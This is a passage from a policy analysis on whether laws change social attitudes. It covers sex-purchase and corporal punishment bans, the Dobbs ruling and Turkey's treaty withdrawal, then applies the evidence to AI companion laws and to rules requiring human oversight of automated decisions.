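A smaller problem is that Sweden, the comparison country, had already banned buying sex in 1999. Kjønnsforskning.no's *Sex Purchase Act has altered Swedes’ attitudes towards prostitution* (2017) reports that support for the Swedish law has grown. If that law were still changing Swedes' attitudes, the comparison would understate the effect of Norway's law.

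After Norway criminalized buying sex, behavior changed more than opinion. The Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Evaluation of Norwegian legislation criminalising the buying of sexual services* found that Oslo's street market had settled at 40% to 65% of its earlier size by 2014. It also concluded, based partly on Kotsadam and Jakobsson's study, that the law had affected attitudes. That is a generous reading, because the study's result was limited to Oslo and young people.

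Fernández-Cornejo (2021) found in a survey experiment that different legal approaches to buying sex can influence how acceptable people find it. But participants were reacting to a described case, not to a law they lived under.

### Sweden's ban on hitting children

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children, including by parents. The ban had no penalties of its own, so it had to work mainly through its message. The government explained it on milk cartons, and within two years almost every Swede had heard of it.

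*Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban* (Durrant, 1999) examined whether the ban had met its goals, one of which was to change public attitudes. Durrant credited the ban and the education campaigns with changing the social climate, and noted that support for corporal punishment had fallen from 35% in 1971 to 26% in 1981 and 11% in 1994.

Roberts (2000), in *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment*, gathered every available opinion survey and found that support for corporal punishment had begun to fall years before the ban, and that the ban did not speed up the fall. Roberts thought changing opinion might have produced the law.

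The yearly figures appear in Larzelere (2004), *Sweden's smacking ban*, a pamphlet from two British groups that campaign against such bans. In 1965, 53% of Swedes agreed that a child has to be given corporal punishment from time to time. By 1978, the year before the ban, 26% agreed, and the share was the same in 1979 and 1981. Pollsters then dropped the question. The 11% from 1994 counts people who were positive about mild physical punishment, but in the same survey 34% agreed at least partly that it is sometimes necessary. Neither number is safely comparable with the 26%, so nobody knows how far opinion moved after 1981.

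Sweden had already removed parents' legal right to use corporal punishment in 1966, so most of the fall in support came after a change in the law, though before the better-known ban of 1979. But the 1966 change probably didn't persuade many people, because in 1971 most Swedes still didn't know about it.

Finland banned corporal punishment in 1984. The share of adults who accepted it at least in exceptional cases was 47% in 1981 and 43% in 1985, according to The Therapeutic Care Journal's *How Historical Attitudes to Violence to Children were Changed*. Acceptance fell from 44% to 35% among women and stayed at 52% among men. These figures compare one survey before the ban with one after, so the fall could be part of an older trend. Nordstjernan's *Swedish law against spanking*, which summarizes international research, reports that support for corporal punishment tends to decline in countries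 with bans, but that the decline seems to begin before the ban.

### The abortion ruling that went against public opinion

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established in 1973. A news site had published a leaked draft of the decision on May 2. Most Americans favored legal abortion, so the ruling went against majority opinion, unlike the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage.

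Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans in April, after the draft ruling leaked in May, and again starting three days after the ruling. They questioned some of the same people each time and also drew large new samples. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| | Same people | New samples |
|---|---|---|
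| Belief that Americans support legal abortion, May to June | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Personal support for legal abortion, May to June | no reliable change | +2.6 |
| Personal moral opposition to abortion, May to June | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| View that *Roe* should be overturned, April to May | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Democrats' belief in the Court's legitimacy, April to June | −11.3 | −11.4 |
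| Republicans' belief in the Court's legitimacy, April to June | +7.8 | +7.1 |

After the ruling restricted abortion, people's estimates of public support for abortion rose. Clark and colleagues suspect that news and social media explain this. They found 21 polls on abortion from around that time, 20 of which showed strong support for abortion rights, and counted about 4 million tweets about such polls right after the ruling. McAdams's idea that a law is evidence of public opinion fits this case poorly, because Supreme Court justices never face an election and people had better evidence of what the public thought.

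People did follow the Court on narrower questions. Republicans in particular became more likely to say that *Roe* should be overturned. The Mississippi law in the case banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and people's average estimate of when a fetus becomes viable dropped from just above 15 weeks to just below. They seem to have adopted the Court's legal opinion and the 15-week line without changing their moral views.

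The May survey is a late starting point for the questions on norms and personal support, because respondents had known about the leak for 11 days. The psychologists' article in Behavioral Scientist partly fills this gap. They had been tracking about 3,000 people for two years. After the leak, those people's opinions stayed the same, but their estimate of public support grew by about half as much as it had after the marriage ruling. None of this evidence shows whether opinion changed after people had lived under state abortion bans for months or years.

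The 2.6-point increase in personal support in the new samples might be a small backlash. The increase did not appear among the people surveyed repeatedly, so the evidence for backlash against the ruling itself is weak. The evidence that Democrats turned against the Court is much stronger.

### Turkey withdraws from a treaty

A government can also withdraw a public commitment while leaving the penalties in place. Turkey joined the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on preventing violence against women, in 2011. It withdrew in March 2021, arguing that people who wanted to "normalize homosexuality" had hijacked the treaty. Turkey's own law against domestic violence stayed in force, and ministers promised that enforcement wouldn't change.

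Aşık and Mocan (2024), in *The Signaling Value of Government Action*, used press reports of 2,718 murders of women between 2014 and 2022, collected by the news outlet Bianet. After adjusting for the pandemic, seasons and local trends, they estimated that the withdrawal led to 22% more murders of women, or about 66 a year, mostly by intimate partners. Because the whole country withdrew on the same day, they used murders of men as the comparison, and those did not increase. Their version with police data gives about 65 more murders of women a year. The increase was larger in provinces with less education and in those with more support for the governing parties.

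The size of the effect depends on how one adjusts for the pandemic, because lockdowns seem to have reduced murders of women. Without an adjustment, the estimate is closer to 50 a year. The government counted 336 murders in 2019, 268 in 2020 and 307 in 2021, so the count rose in the year of the withdrawal but stayed below its 2019 level. Bianet's count rose from 309 in 2020 to 355 in 2021.

Aşık and Mocan also acknowledge that police and prosecutors may have become more lenient, which they couldn't check because Turkey doesn't publish the data. Very few people commit murder, so most Turks' attitudes may not have changed, while some violent men may have concluded that others would now tolerate more.

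*Lenin's Shadow on the Istanbul Convention* (Mocan and Orak, 2025) compares European countries that had joined the treaty with countries that had signed but not yet ratified it. Joining made less-educated people less likely to accept violence against women, but in the former Eastern Bloc it did so only among those who were teenagers or younger in 1990. Attitudes to tax evasion, bribery and drug use didn't change, so the treaty seems to have reduced acceptance of violence against women without increasing general respect for rules.

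Violence can also fall while attitudes stay the same. Asik, Erten and colleagues (2026) found in *Shielding Women from Violence* that Turkey's violence prevention centers reduced violence by partners but had no detectable effect on gender attitudes. They think the centers worked by giving women better access to protection.

### Forty years of one system, thirty of another

Reunification in 1990 replaced East Germany's laws with West Germany's almost immediately. *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used this change to study whether a political system shapes what people want from government. East Germans, especially older ones, still favored state intervention more than West Germans did. The gap was narrowing, but at a pace that would take one or two generations to close it.

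A survey asked who should be responsible for supporting the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say it should mainly be the state. Because answers to all five questions differed in the same direction, they are closer to evidence about a value than the results of most surveys on single laws.

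*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) added answers from 2017 and found that the gap had shrunk by 4 to 12 points in 20 years and was closing more slowly than before. Most of the change after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, while individuals followed over time hardly moved closer together. Some differences appeared even among people born after reunification whose parents had lived in the East, so families seem to pass these views on.

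A new legal order therefore did little to change the values of adults within 27 years. The old order had apparently shaped those values, but it also had its own schools, press and planned economy, so its laws may have contributed little. High unemployment in the East after 1990 also explains part of the gap.

Young people's attitudes also changed most in Norway and the former Eastern Bloc. Aşık and Mocan cite a similar finding by Sanin from Rwanda, where a law against domestic violence led to more divorces. Women who were still children in 1994 and saw those divorces among older women became less tolerant of such violence.

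### The laws side by side

The table compares the main laws that researchers studied with before-and-after measurements. It leaves out German reunification because it changed so much at once. The entries about conditions are rough judgments.

| Law | Whom it binds | Act visible | Result soon felt | Easy to enforce | Group identity | Opinion already moving | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
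| Bag charges, Wales and England | Stores and shoppers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Bag use fell sharply; wider outlook barely changed |
| Seat belt laws, Europe | Drivers and passengers | Yes | Comfort only | Yes | No | Unclear | Belt use rose; attitudes to belts improved |
| Smoking bans, Ireland and France | Smokers and owners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Slowly | Indoor smoking fell; support for the bans rose |
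| School busing, Charlotte | Schools and families | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Schools integrated; attitudes softened |
| Same-sex marriage or partnership, US states and Europe | Officials | Partly | By few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attitudes improved modestly; partnership results conflict |
| US marriage ruling, 2015 | Officials in 15 states | Partly | By few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perceived norms rose; bias rose briefly in the 15 states |
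| Data protection, EU | Organizations | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Awareness rose; sense of control did not |
| Social media age limit, Australia | Platforms | Partly | By few | No | No | Probably | Accounts and perceived use fell; parents' support did not change |
| Voting duty abolished, Switzerland | Voters | Partly | No | Yes | No | In one canton | Turnout fell; attitudes not measured |
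| Poll tax, Britain | Nearly all adults | No | Yes | No | Partly | Against the tax | Evasion rose for years; attitudes not measured |
| Ban on buying sex, Norway | Buyers | Mostly in Oslo | Mostly in Oslo | Partly | No | Unclear | Market shrank; attitudes changed in Oslo and among the young |
| Ban on hitting children, Sweden | Parents | No | No | No | No | Yes | No visible effect on attitudes by 1981 |
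| Abortion ruling, US | No one directly; frees states to ban | No | By few at first | Varies | Yes | Toward abortion rights | Perceived support for abortion rose; attitudes mostly stayed the same |
| Treaty withdrawal, Turkey | No one directly | No | No | Law unchanged | Yes | Unclear | Murders of women probably rose; attitudes not measured |

Attitudes changed more where people soon felt the law's results, as with smoke-free pubs, seat belts and Charlotte's schools, than they did with data protection, the Australian age limit and Sweden's ban. But the first three laws also covered visible conduct and were easy to enforce, so we can't tell from the table which of these conditions mattered. The best clue comes from Norway, where everyone had the same law and penalties, and opinion moved in the city where people could see the difference, though that is only one city. Easy enforcement is probably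 not essential, since attitudes also changed in Shanghai, where many workplaces struggled to enforce their smoking ban.

Laws seem able to change attitudes tied to a group's identity, at least in some cases. Charlotte's parents softened on busing, and American state laws seem to have sped up acceptance of same-sex marriage. Such attitudes may change less in the first weeks after a court ruling, but the evidence for this comes from only two rulings by the same court.

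The evidence for other conditions is equally thin. Only data protection law and the Australian age limit mainly bind companies, and users rarely notice the results of either, so their weak effect on attitudes may have nothing to do with whom they bind. Only the poll tax and the abortion ruling clearly went against public opinion, and in both cases the public reacted by moving further from the law. The idea that withdrawing a law's message can change behavior comes from two studies, in Switzerland and Turkey, and neither measured attitudes.

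Public opinion was also already shifting before most of the laws that seem to have changed attitudes, so some of those laws may get credit for changes they didn't cause.

### Laws that nobody studied

Researchers tend to choose laws that seem to have changed something, and journals may prefer to publish studies that find effects. Suppose 10 of every 100 laws change attitudes. If researchers study 8 of those 10 and only 12 of the other 90, then 8 of the 20 laws they study, or 40%, will have changed attitudes, four times the true rate.

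Evidence on how laws affect attitudes can be sparse. *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023), which argues for such bans, reports that more than a third of UN member states have prohibited all corporal punishment, but that research comparing attitudes or behavior before and after exists for only a few. Sweden, the most cited example, was the first country to ban it, and public opinion there had turned against it before the ban.

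Studying famous laws could also bias the evidence the other way. Laws on abortion or marriage attract researchers because people care about them, and people with strong convictions are harder to persuade. A law on a subject few people have thought about might change more minds without anyone measuring it.

Studies that begin before anyone knows a law's effect are less exposed to this problem. Kotsadam and Jakobsson sent out their first questionnaire before Norway's ban, and the surveys around the 2015 marriage ruling and the Australian age limit also began beforehand. Attitudes changed little in all three cases. The Irish smoking study also began before the ban, but it found that the share of smokers who wanted smoke-free pubs more than tripled.

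## What can laws on AI companions do to norms about them?

On January 1, 2027, New York will ban a dozen features of AI companions for users under 18. Researchers have less than a month left to survey New Yorkers before the ban starts, as Kotsadam and Jakobsson surveyed Norwegians before the law on buying sex. Most of the evidence on companion laws already in force is indirect. It comes from polls on who uses companions, experiments on the notices the laws require, and what happened after older laws.

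### How many people have a companion, and what others think

The number of people who use AI companions depends heavily on what counts as companion use. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey by Elon University, in which 27% of American adults who use the internet said they had used a chatbot for at least one social or emotional purpose in the past six months. These purposes included amusing oneself, which 66% of this group had done, so the 27% includes many people who were only playing around. Within the group, 31% called their chatbot a friend (about 8% of online adults), and 9% had used one for romantic chat (about 2%).

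The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in February when it asked all adults a narrower question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and fewer for companionship. Such use seems more common among teenagers. A survey cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) found that about three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, but it also counted general chatbots that teenagers used to talk about their day.

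Some of these attachments are strong. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active users of Replika, a companion app, rated it as closer and more supportive than a close friend. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, and almost as much as losing a pet. The Elon survey covered more casual users. When asked how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters, 24% said a lot and 36% said not at all. In the same survey, 59% said they would rather talk to friends or family, and 11% preferred AI.

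In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 92% said they were unlikely to consider an AI partner, including 88% who chose the strongest answer, "not likely at all". The poll is weak evidence about stigma, because people who don't want an AI partner themselves may not object to a neighbor having one.

There is little direct evidence on stigma. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, fewer than one in five told Pew that fear of judgment was a reason. But Pew asked about chatbots in general, and someone who readily admits to using one for spreadsheets may not tell anyone about talking to it every night. In the Elon survey, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and many explained in their written answers that it didn't judge them. Others strongly disapproved of using AI this way, including one chatbot user who wrote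 that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me".

If companion users expect that kind of reaction, some will hide their use from pollsters too. A list experiment could estimate how many do. There may also be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people use companions but each believes that almost nobody else does. To test for this, researchers would have to ask people how common they think companion use is and compare their guesses with the list experiment's estimate of actual use.

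### What the laws require

The table groups the laws and bills by the message that people are likely to take from them.

| Likely message | Laws and bills | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A companion is a machine, and some users are at risk | New York's 2025 law; California's SB 243; similar laws in nine other states | New York's in force since November 2025, California's since January 2026 |
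| Anyone talking to a chatbot should know it | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| Companions can harm children | New York's 2026 law; California's 2026 law; the GUARD Act and other federal bills | Governors signed the state laws in the fall; the federal bills are pending |
| Emotional dependence on AI is unhealthy | China's measures on humanlike AI services | In force since July 15, 2026 |
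| An AI cannot be a spouse or a person | Ohio's House Bill 469; personhood laws in Idaho and Utah | Idaho legislated in 2022 and Utah in 2024; Ohio's bill dates from 2025 |

Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 American states with chatbot laws in June in *Chatbot laws*. The laws mainly require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to AI. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), five states, including New York, require a reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the three-hour reminder only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. All the laws also require companies to respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm, usually by referring them to a crisis line.

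More recent laws regulate how a companion behaves. New York's October law, as described in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), bars a companion from suggesting to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or has an actual relationship with the child. The ban also covers flattery, sexual material and encouraging secrecy. The article describes only the state attorney general's office as able to sue, and a court could order a company to pay damages or shut the chatbot down. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that companies must check users' ages in several ways, at least one of which doesn't rely on a government ID.

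California's September law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Congress has moved more slowly. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office, but the full Senate has not voted on it. In June the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 to 117, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws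 proliferate* reports that the version that left committee included chatbot disclosure and breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use. A Senate committee has since advanced four bills of its own, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicts a clash because several senators consider the House package too weak.

China's measures address dependence directly, for adults as well as children. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to step in when a user showed signs of dependence, and to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. By contrast, Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and void any attempt to marry one. Since no American state recognizes such marriages anyway, the marriage clause could change little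 except opinion.

### What a "not human" reminder does

The best test of a label on its own is an experiment run in Britain in the week before the EU's disclosure duty began to apply. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults chatted with an AI that argued for a government policy. A third saw no notice, a third saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's "AI-generated" label, and the rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and hide that goal.

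The label made no difference. Opinion moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without it and 13.1 points with it, and people felt equally warm toward the chatbot. 98% of people remembered the label, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group that saw no notice, 98% to 99% said so. Revealing the instructions cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points. It also led participants to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to favor stronger penalties for the campaign.

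This chatbot was not a companion, and no one had a months-long relationship with it. But companion users are, if anything, less likely to be unsure what they are talking to. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed how people describe these conversations and found that they knew the AI was artificial but still found the conversations emotionally significant.

A chatbot that keeps reminding its user, in its own words, that it is an AI may have more effect. Kim and colleagues showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each child, two short written conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there, while in the other it was kind but impersonal and mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings. The table shows the children's average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

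| | Warm style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Closeness fell the most. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, although the ratings differed more on helpfulness than on trust. Parents were more likely than children to prefer the transparent style. Children who preferred the warm style reported worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety. The study can't isolate the effect of the reminder, because the transparent chatbot also left out the first person, the praise and the promises. The children also read the conversations instead of having them.

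*CompanionSim* (2026) had people rate simulated companion conversations and compared the effects of different chatbot behaviors. When a chatbot stated that it was an AI, people liked it less and had less cognitive trust in it (roughly, confidence in its competence). These statements were not among the behaviors that reduced affective, or emotional, trust. If that holds outside simulations, reminding people that a companion is an AI might make them doubt its advice without weakening their attachment to it, and the attachment is what worries legislators.

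Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminders can do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, their February 2026 opinion paper says it is a mistake to expect much from reminders when users have knowingly sought out a chatbot. If someone turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, a reminder that it isn't human may deepen their distress. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes one of their examples, a young person whose last message before suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. WUWM reports that they also think reminders may encourage people to confide more, even though the law doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot as it protects what they tell a doctor. That fits the Elon answers,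 since people who value a listener that can't judge them may find the reminder reassuring.

The researchers' paper is an argument, not an experiment, and one message can't show what caused a death. They don't oppose all reminders, but they think the harm depends on the subject of the conversation. They call for research on the wording and timing of reminders and on how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). A rule that triggers a reminder every three hours doesn't account for what the user is saying at the time.

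### Reminders will probably change few opinions

The closest precedent is data protection law, whose consent banners did not make Europeans feel more in control of their data. People have even less reason to reconsider when a notice repeats what they already know, and someone who chats for twenty minutes at a time won't see a reminder that appears only after three hours.

The comparison with cookie banners could fail because a companion's reminder interrupts a conversation that the user cares about, so people may notice and resent it more. If users respond like the children in Kim's study, rules that change how a companion talks throughout a conversation, like New York's, should have a larger effect than periodic notices. But users could feel less close to one chatbot without coming to think that people shouldn't befriend chatbots.

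Differences between state laws make it possible to test whether reminders change minds. If they do, teenagers in Connecticut and Washington, who are supposed to see them hourly, should change their opinions more than teenagers in Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon. Researchers would need to ask the same teenagers before and after whether it is a good idea to have an AI as a friend. The comparison would not work if companies applied the strictest schedule everywhere for simplicity. A company could run a more reliable test by randomly varying the time between reminders and recording both opinions and signs of distress.

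Disclosing a companion's purpose is more promising, because the British experiment suggests that people react to learning what a system is meant to do. For companions, this would mean a notice that the company designed the product to keep users talking, if that is true. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users already said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, and 35% said it agreed with them too much.

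### Stigma has little to act on

Few people will think worse of companion users because of these laws, and fewer users will feel that disapproval. The laws place no duty on users, so an adult with an AI girlfriend isn't breaking them. Most use is also private, which limits the pressure to conform because, in Bénabou and Tirole's model, that pressure comes from what onlookers conclude.

Suppose a person loses 4 points of esteem when friends learn that they use an AI companion, and friends find out about one user in ten. The average user then loses 0.4 points. If a law doubled the friends' disapproval, the average user would lose another 0.4 points, while someone whose use was visible to everyone, as a smoker's is in a pub, would lose another 4.

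Norway's ban on buying sex supports the same conclusion, since opinion in the general population changed only in Oslo, where people could see prostitution.

Private conduct can still become a public topic, though. Millions of people who have never met a companion user learn about them through news reports and lawsuits, usually when a user is in crisis. Users can also feel ashamed even if nobody knows about their use, if they come to share the disapproval. And nearly everyone avoids AI romance, which is the situation in which the model predicts the harshest judgment of exceptions. If use became visible, say because people wore their companions as devices, the law's message would have more opportunity to affect norms.

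List experiments run before and after a law would show whether hidden use grows. Researchers should also ask people to read about a companion user and judge that person's character, as Lane and colleagues did, in one state with a companion law and one without. If the ratings are the same in both states, the law has not added stigma.

### Age limits may change what families think is normal

Australia's age limit for social media most clearly affected beliefs about other people's children and how much pressure parents felt. A ban on AI companions for minors could have similar effects. A parent who refuses to allow a companion app could point to the law, and a child might conclude that having an AI friend is not something children do. Parents' own approval of the ban probably won't change much, since approval of the age limit barely changed in Australia.

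This effect could be much smaller for AI companions than for social media. Parents feel pressure to allow Instagram because a child without it misses what classmates are posting and talking about. A child without an AI companion may miss nothing that classmates would notice, so there may be little pressure for a law to relieve. Children may also talk to a general chatbot they use for homework, which parents have no reason to forbid.

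Beliefs may also change in the opposite direction. Many parents have probably never thought about whether their child confides in a chatbot. A law that bans a dozen unsafe features, and a governor's press conference about it, could persuade them that most children do. In Australia, researchers began their surveys after a year of publicity, so they would have missed such an effect.

New York offers the best chance to find out. Researchers could ask children and parents there and in a state without a companion law, such as Pennsylvania, how many children they think have an AI friend. They would have to ask this month and again in the spring. If they survey different children each time, they need about 650 per state in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point change, like the one in Australia. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 3,100.

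### Disapproval should fall on the companies

In the experiments on legal limits, people thought worse of whoever broke the law, and only companies can break the laws on AI companions. A New Yorker who learns in February that an app told a 14-year-old it loved her would probably judge the company more harshly than they would have for the same conversation before the law. Participants in the British experiment who saw the chatbot's instructions likewise turned against the campaign behind it.

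People first have to know that a company has broken the law, and that will be difficult. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Flattery has no clear threshold like a 70 mph speed limit, and only the child sees the flattery.

The laws may also miss the products that people use. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, but only 8% had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion service. MultiState reports that most state laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, including virtual assistants. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies lobbying for rules that leave out some of their key products.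 Where they succeed, someone who treats a general assistant as a friend may never encounter the law.

Companies that do comply could also anger their users instead of their critics. Europeans rarely noticed what data protection law did for them, but a devoted user will quickly notice if a companion turns cold. Irish smokers came to like their ban because it made pubs better, but a lonely teenager may feel the change on January 1 as a loss. In Kim's study, the children who preferred the warm chatbot had the weakest relationships. Some users may move to apps that ignore the law. Researchers should therefore ask users whether they blame the company or the state when a companion changes, and keep surveying those who leave.

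### Light rules may make companions seem acceptable

Regulating something also signals that it is permitted. Bénabou and Tirole showed why people might take a light penalty as a sign of little harm, and the parents in Haifa may have read their small fine that way. In most states, an adult's AI companion must mainly disclose that it is a machine and respond to talk of suicide. People could reasonably infer that officials examined AI friendship and found it safe enough with a notice. California now also requires independent audits, and companies that pass will presumably advertise it.

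The comparison with Haifa is weak in one respect, because parents there learned only the price of being late. Public discussion of companion laws includes stories of teenagers who died, and one of the laws is named after a victim, so people may remember that companions can be dangerous rather than that the law permits them. American cigarette packets have carried warnings since the 1960s, and nobody seems to have taken the warnings as an endorsement.

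How people read these laws also depends on whom they trust. In the Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Someone who thinks Google helped write the rules will not take them as proof of safety, or of danger. But companions are not yet a partisan issue. The GUARD Act passed its committee without a dissenting vote, and a Republican and a Democrat jointly lead the SAFE KIDS Act, another federal bill, as Ripon Advance reports. Bilz and Nadler expect law to change attitudes more easily when an issue is not part of a group's identity, so laws passed soon may have more influence than those passed after the parties take sides.

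A survey experiment could test whether laws on AI companions make them seem more acceptable or more dangerous. Researchers would tell one group that their state requires companion apps to remind users they are talking to an AI, tell another that it bans companions for minors, and tell a third nothing. They would then ask how acceptable it is for an adult to have an AI friend. If the group told about reminders is the most accepting, that would suggest light rules make AI companions seem more legitimate. For a rough check outside the experiment, researchers could compare attitudes in Arizona, where the governor vetoed a companion bill in June, with attitudes in the states that were passing theirs.

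### Bills against AI marriage have little opinion left to change

A ban on marrying an AI would have little room to change opinion in the United States, because 92% of Americans already rule out an AI partner. A French ban on smoking in cars with children would have had about as little.

Such a ban might even backfire. If people take a tough law as evidence that many others want to do what it bans, they may infer from a bill voiding marriages to chatbots that many people want such marriages. To test this, researchers could tell half of a sample about Ohio's bill and then ask everyone how many Americans would marry an AI if they could. A higher estimate in the informed half would mean that the bill had made wanting to marry an AI seem more common.

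The clauses on personhood and sentience could influence norms more, because fewer people have a settled view of whether an AI could feel anything, and Nadler argues that people without settled views are the most willing to take guidance from law. But legislatures may lack credibility on this question. Residents of Iowa City did not look to their council for a policy on nuclear warheads, and people seem unlikely to look to the Ohio legislature for guidance on consciousness. A good test would follow Bilz and Nadler in measuring attitudes toward things the law doesn't cover. If hearing about Utah's law makes people less troubled by someone who torments a chatbot for fun, the law has influenced more than their knowledge of legal status.

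### The case for leaving this norm alone

Some critics think governments should not try to influence how people feel about AI companions. Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, comes closest to this view in the current debate. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* warns against moral panic and argues that many bills copy measures that failed for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose still wants transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Civil liberties groups object to the GUARD Act's broad wording (The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

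A more thorough version of the argument applies to adults. An adult who confides in a companion harms nobody else, and the people most attached to companions may have the fewest alternatives. Official disapproval would make lonely people feel ashamed as well. It would also prejudge whether companions relieve isolation or prolong it, which researchers are still working out. In the Elon survey, 65% of companion users often or sometimes felt comforted afterward, while 15% said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality. Both figures are users' own impressions.

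The main reply is that if legislators stay silent, companies that profit when people keep talking will have the strongest influence on what counts as a normal relationship with an AI. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* found that reliance on AI gradually reshaped some users' expectations of companionship, with no law involved. Defenders of the laws can add that children are a different case, and that nearly all of the strict rules concern them.

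Much of this dispute depends on which law is at issue. A crisis protocol is worth having if it gets one suicidal user to a hotline, whatever it does to opinion, so an objection to steering norms hardly weakens the case for it. A limit on what a companion may say to a 12-year-old can be defended in a similar way if it prevents harm. Ohio's marriage clause is the hardest to defend by its practical effects. Courts already have no basis for treating software as a spouse, which weakens any argument that the clause prevents future disputes over inheritance or medical decisions. The case for it therefore depends almost entirely on whether a legislature should tell adults what to think of relationships with AI companions.

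## Can law shape when people defer to AI and what they hand over to it?

Deference to AI means adopting an AI's judgment while still making the decision oneself. A radiologist defers when software marks a shadow on a scan as cancer and she accepts the finding and signs the report. Delegation to AI means handing over the decision or the action itself. A hospital delegates when its patient portal renews or refuses a prescription without any staff member seeing the request.

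Deference to AI can turn into delegation without anyone announcing it. If a clerk approves every recommendation within seconds, the software is in practice making the decisions, even though the clerk formally makes them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

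### Which rules demand a human

Several laws already try to keep people involved in decisions, but one of the best known has not taken effect.

| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | With some exceptions, no computer may make a serious decision about a person alone | In force since May 2018; the EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee and override them | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
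| Court rules on legal filings | Lawyers answer for everything they file, including what an AI wrote | In force; older than today's AI |
| Illinois's therapy law | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may build superintelligent AI | Bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 |

Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly agrees. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen this rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for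 a contract even if a person could make it instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also opposes the change.

The existing version of Article 22 still applies. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states left the proposed change out of an early draft of their position. They agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

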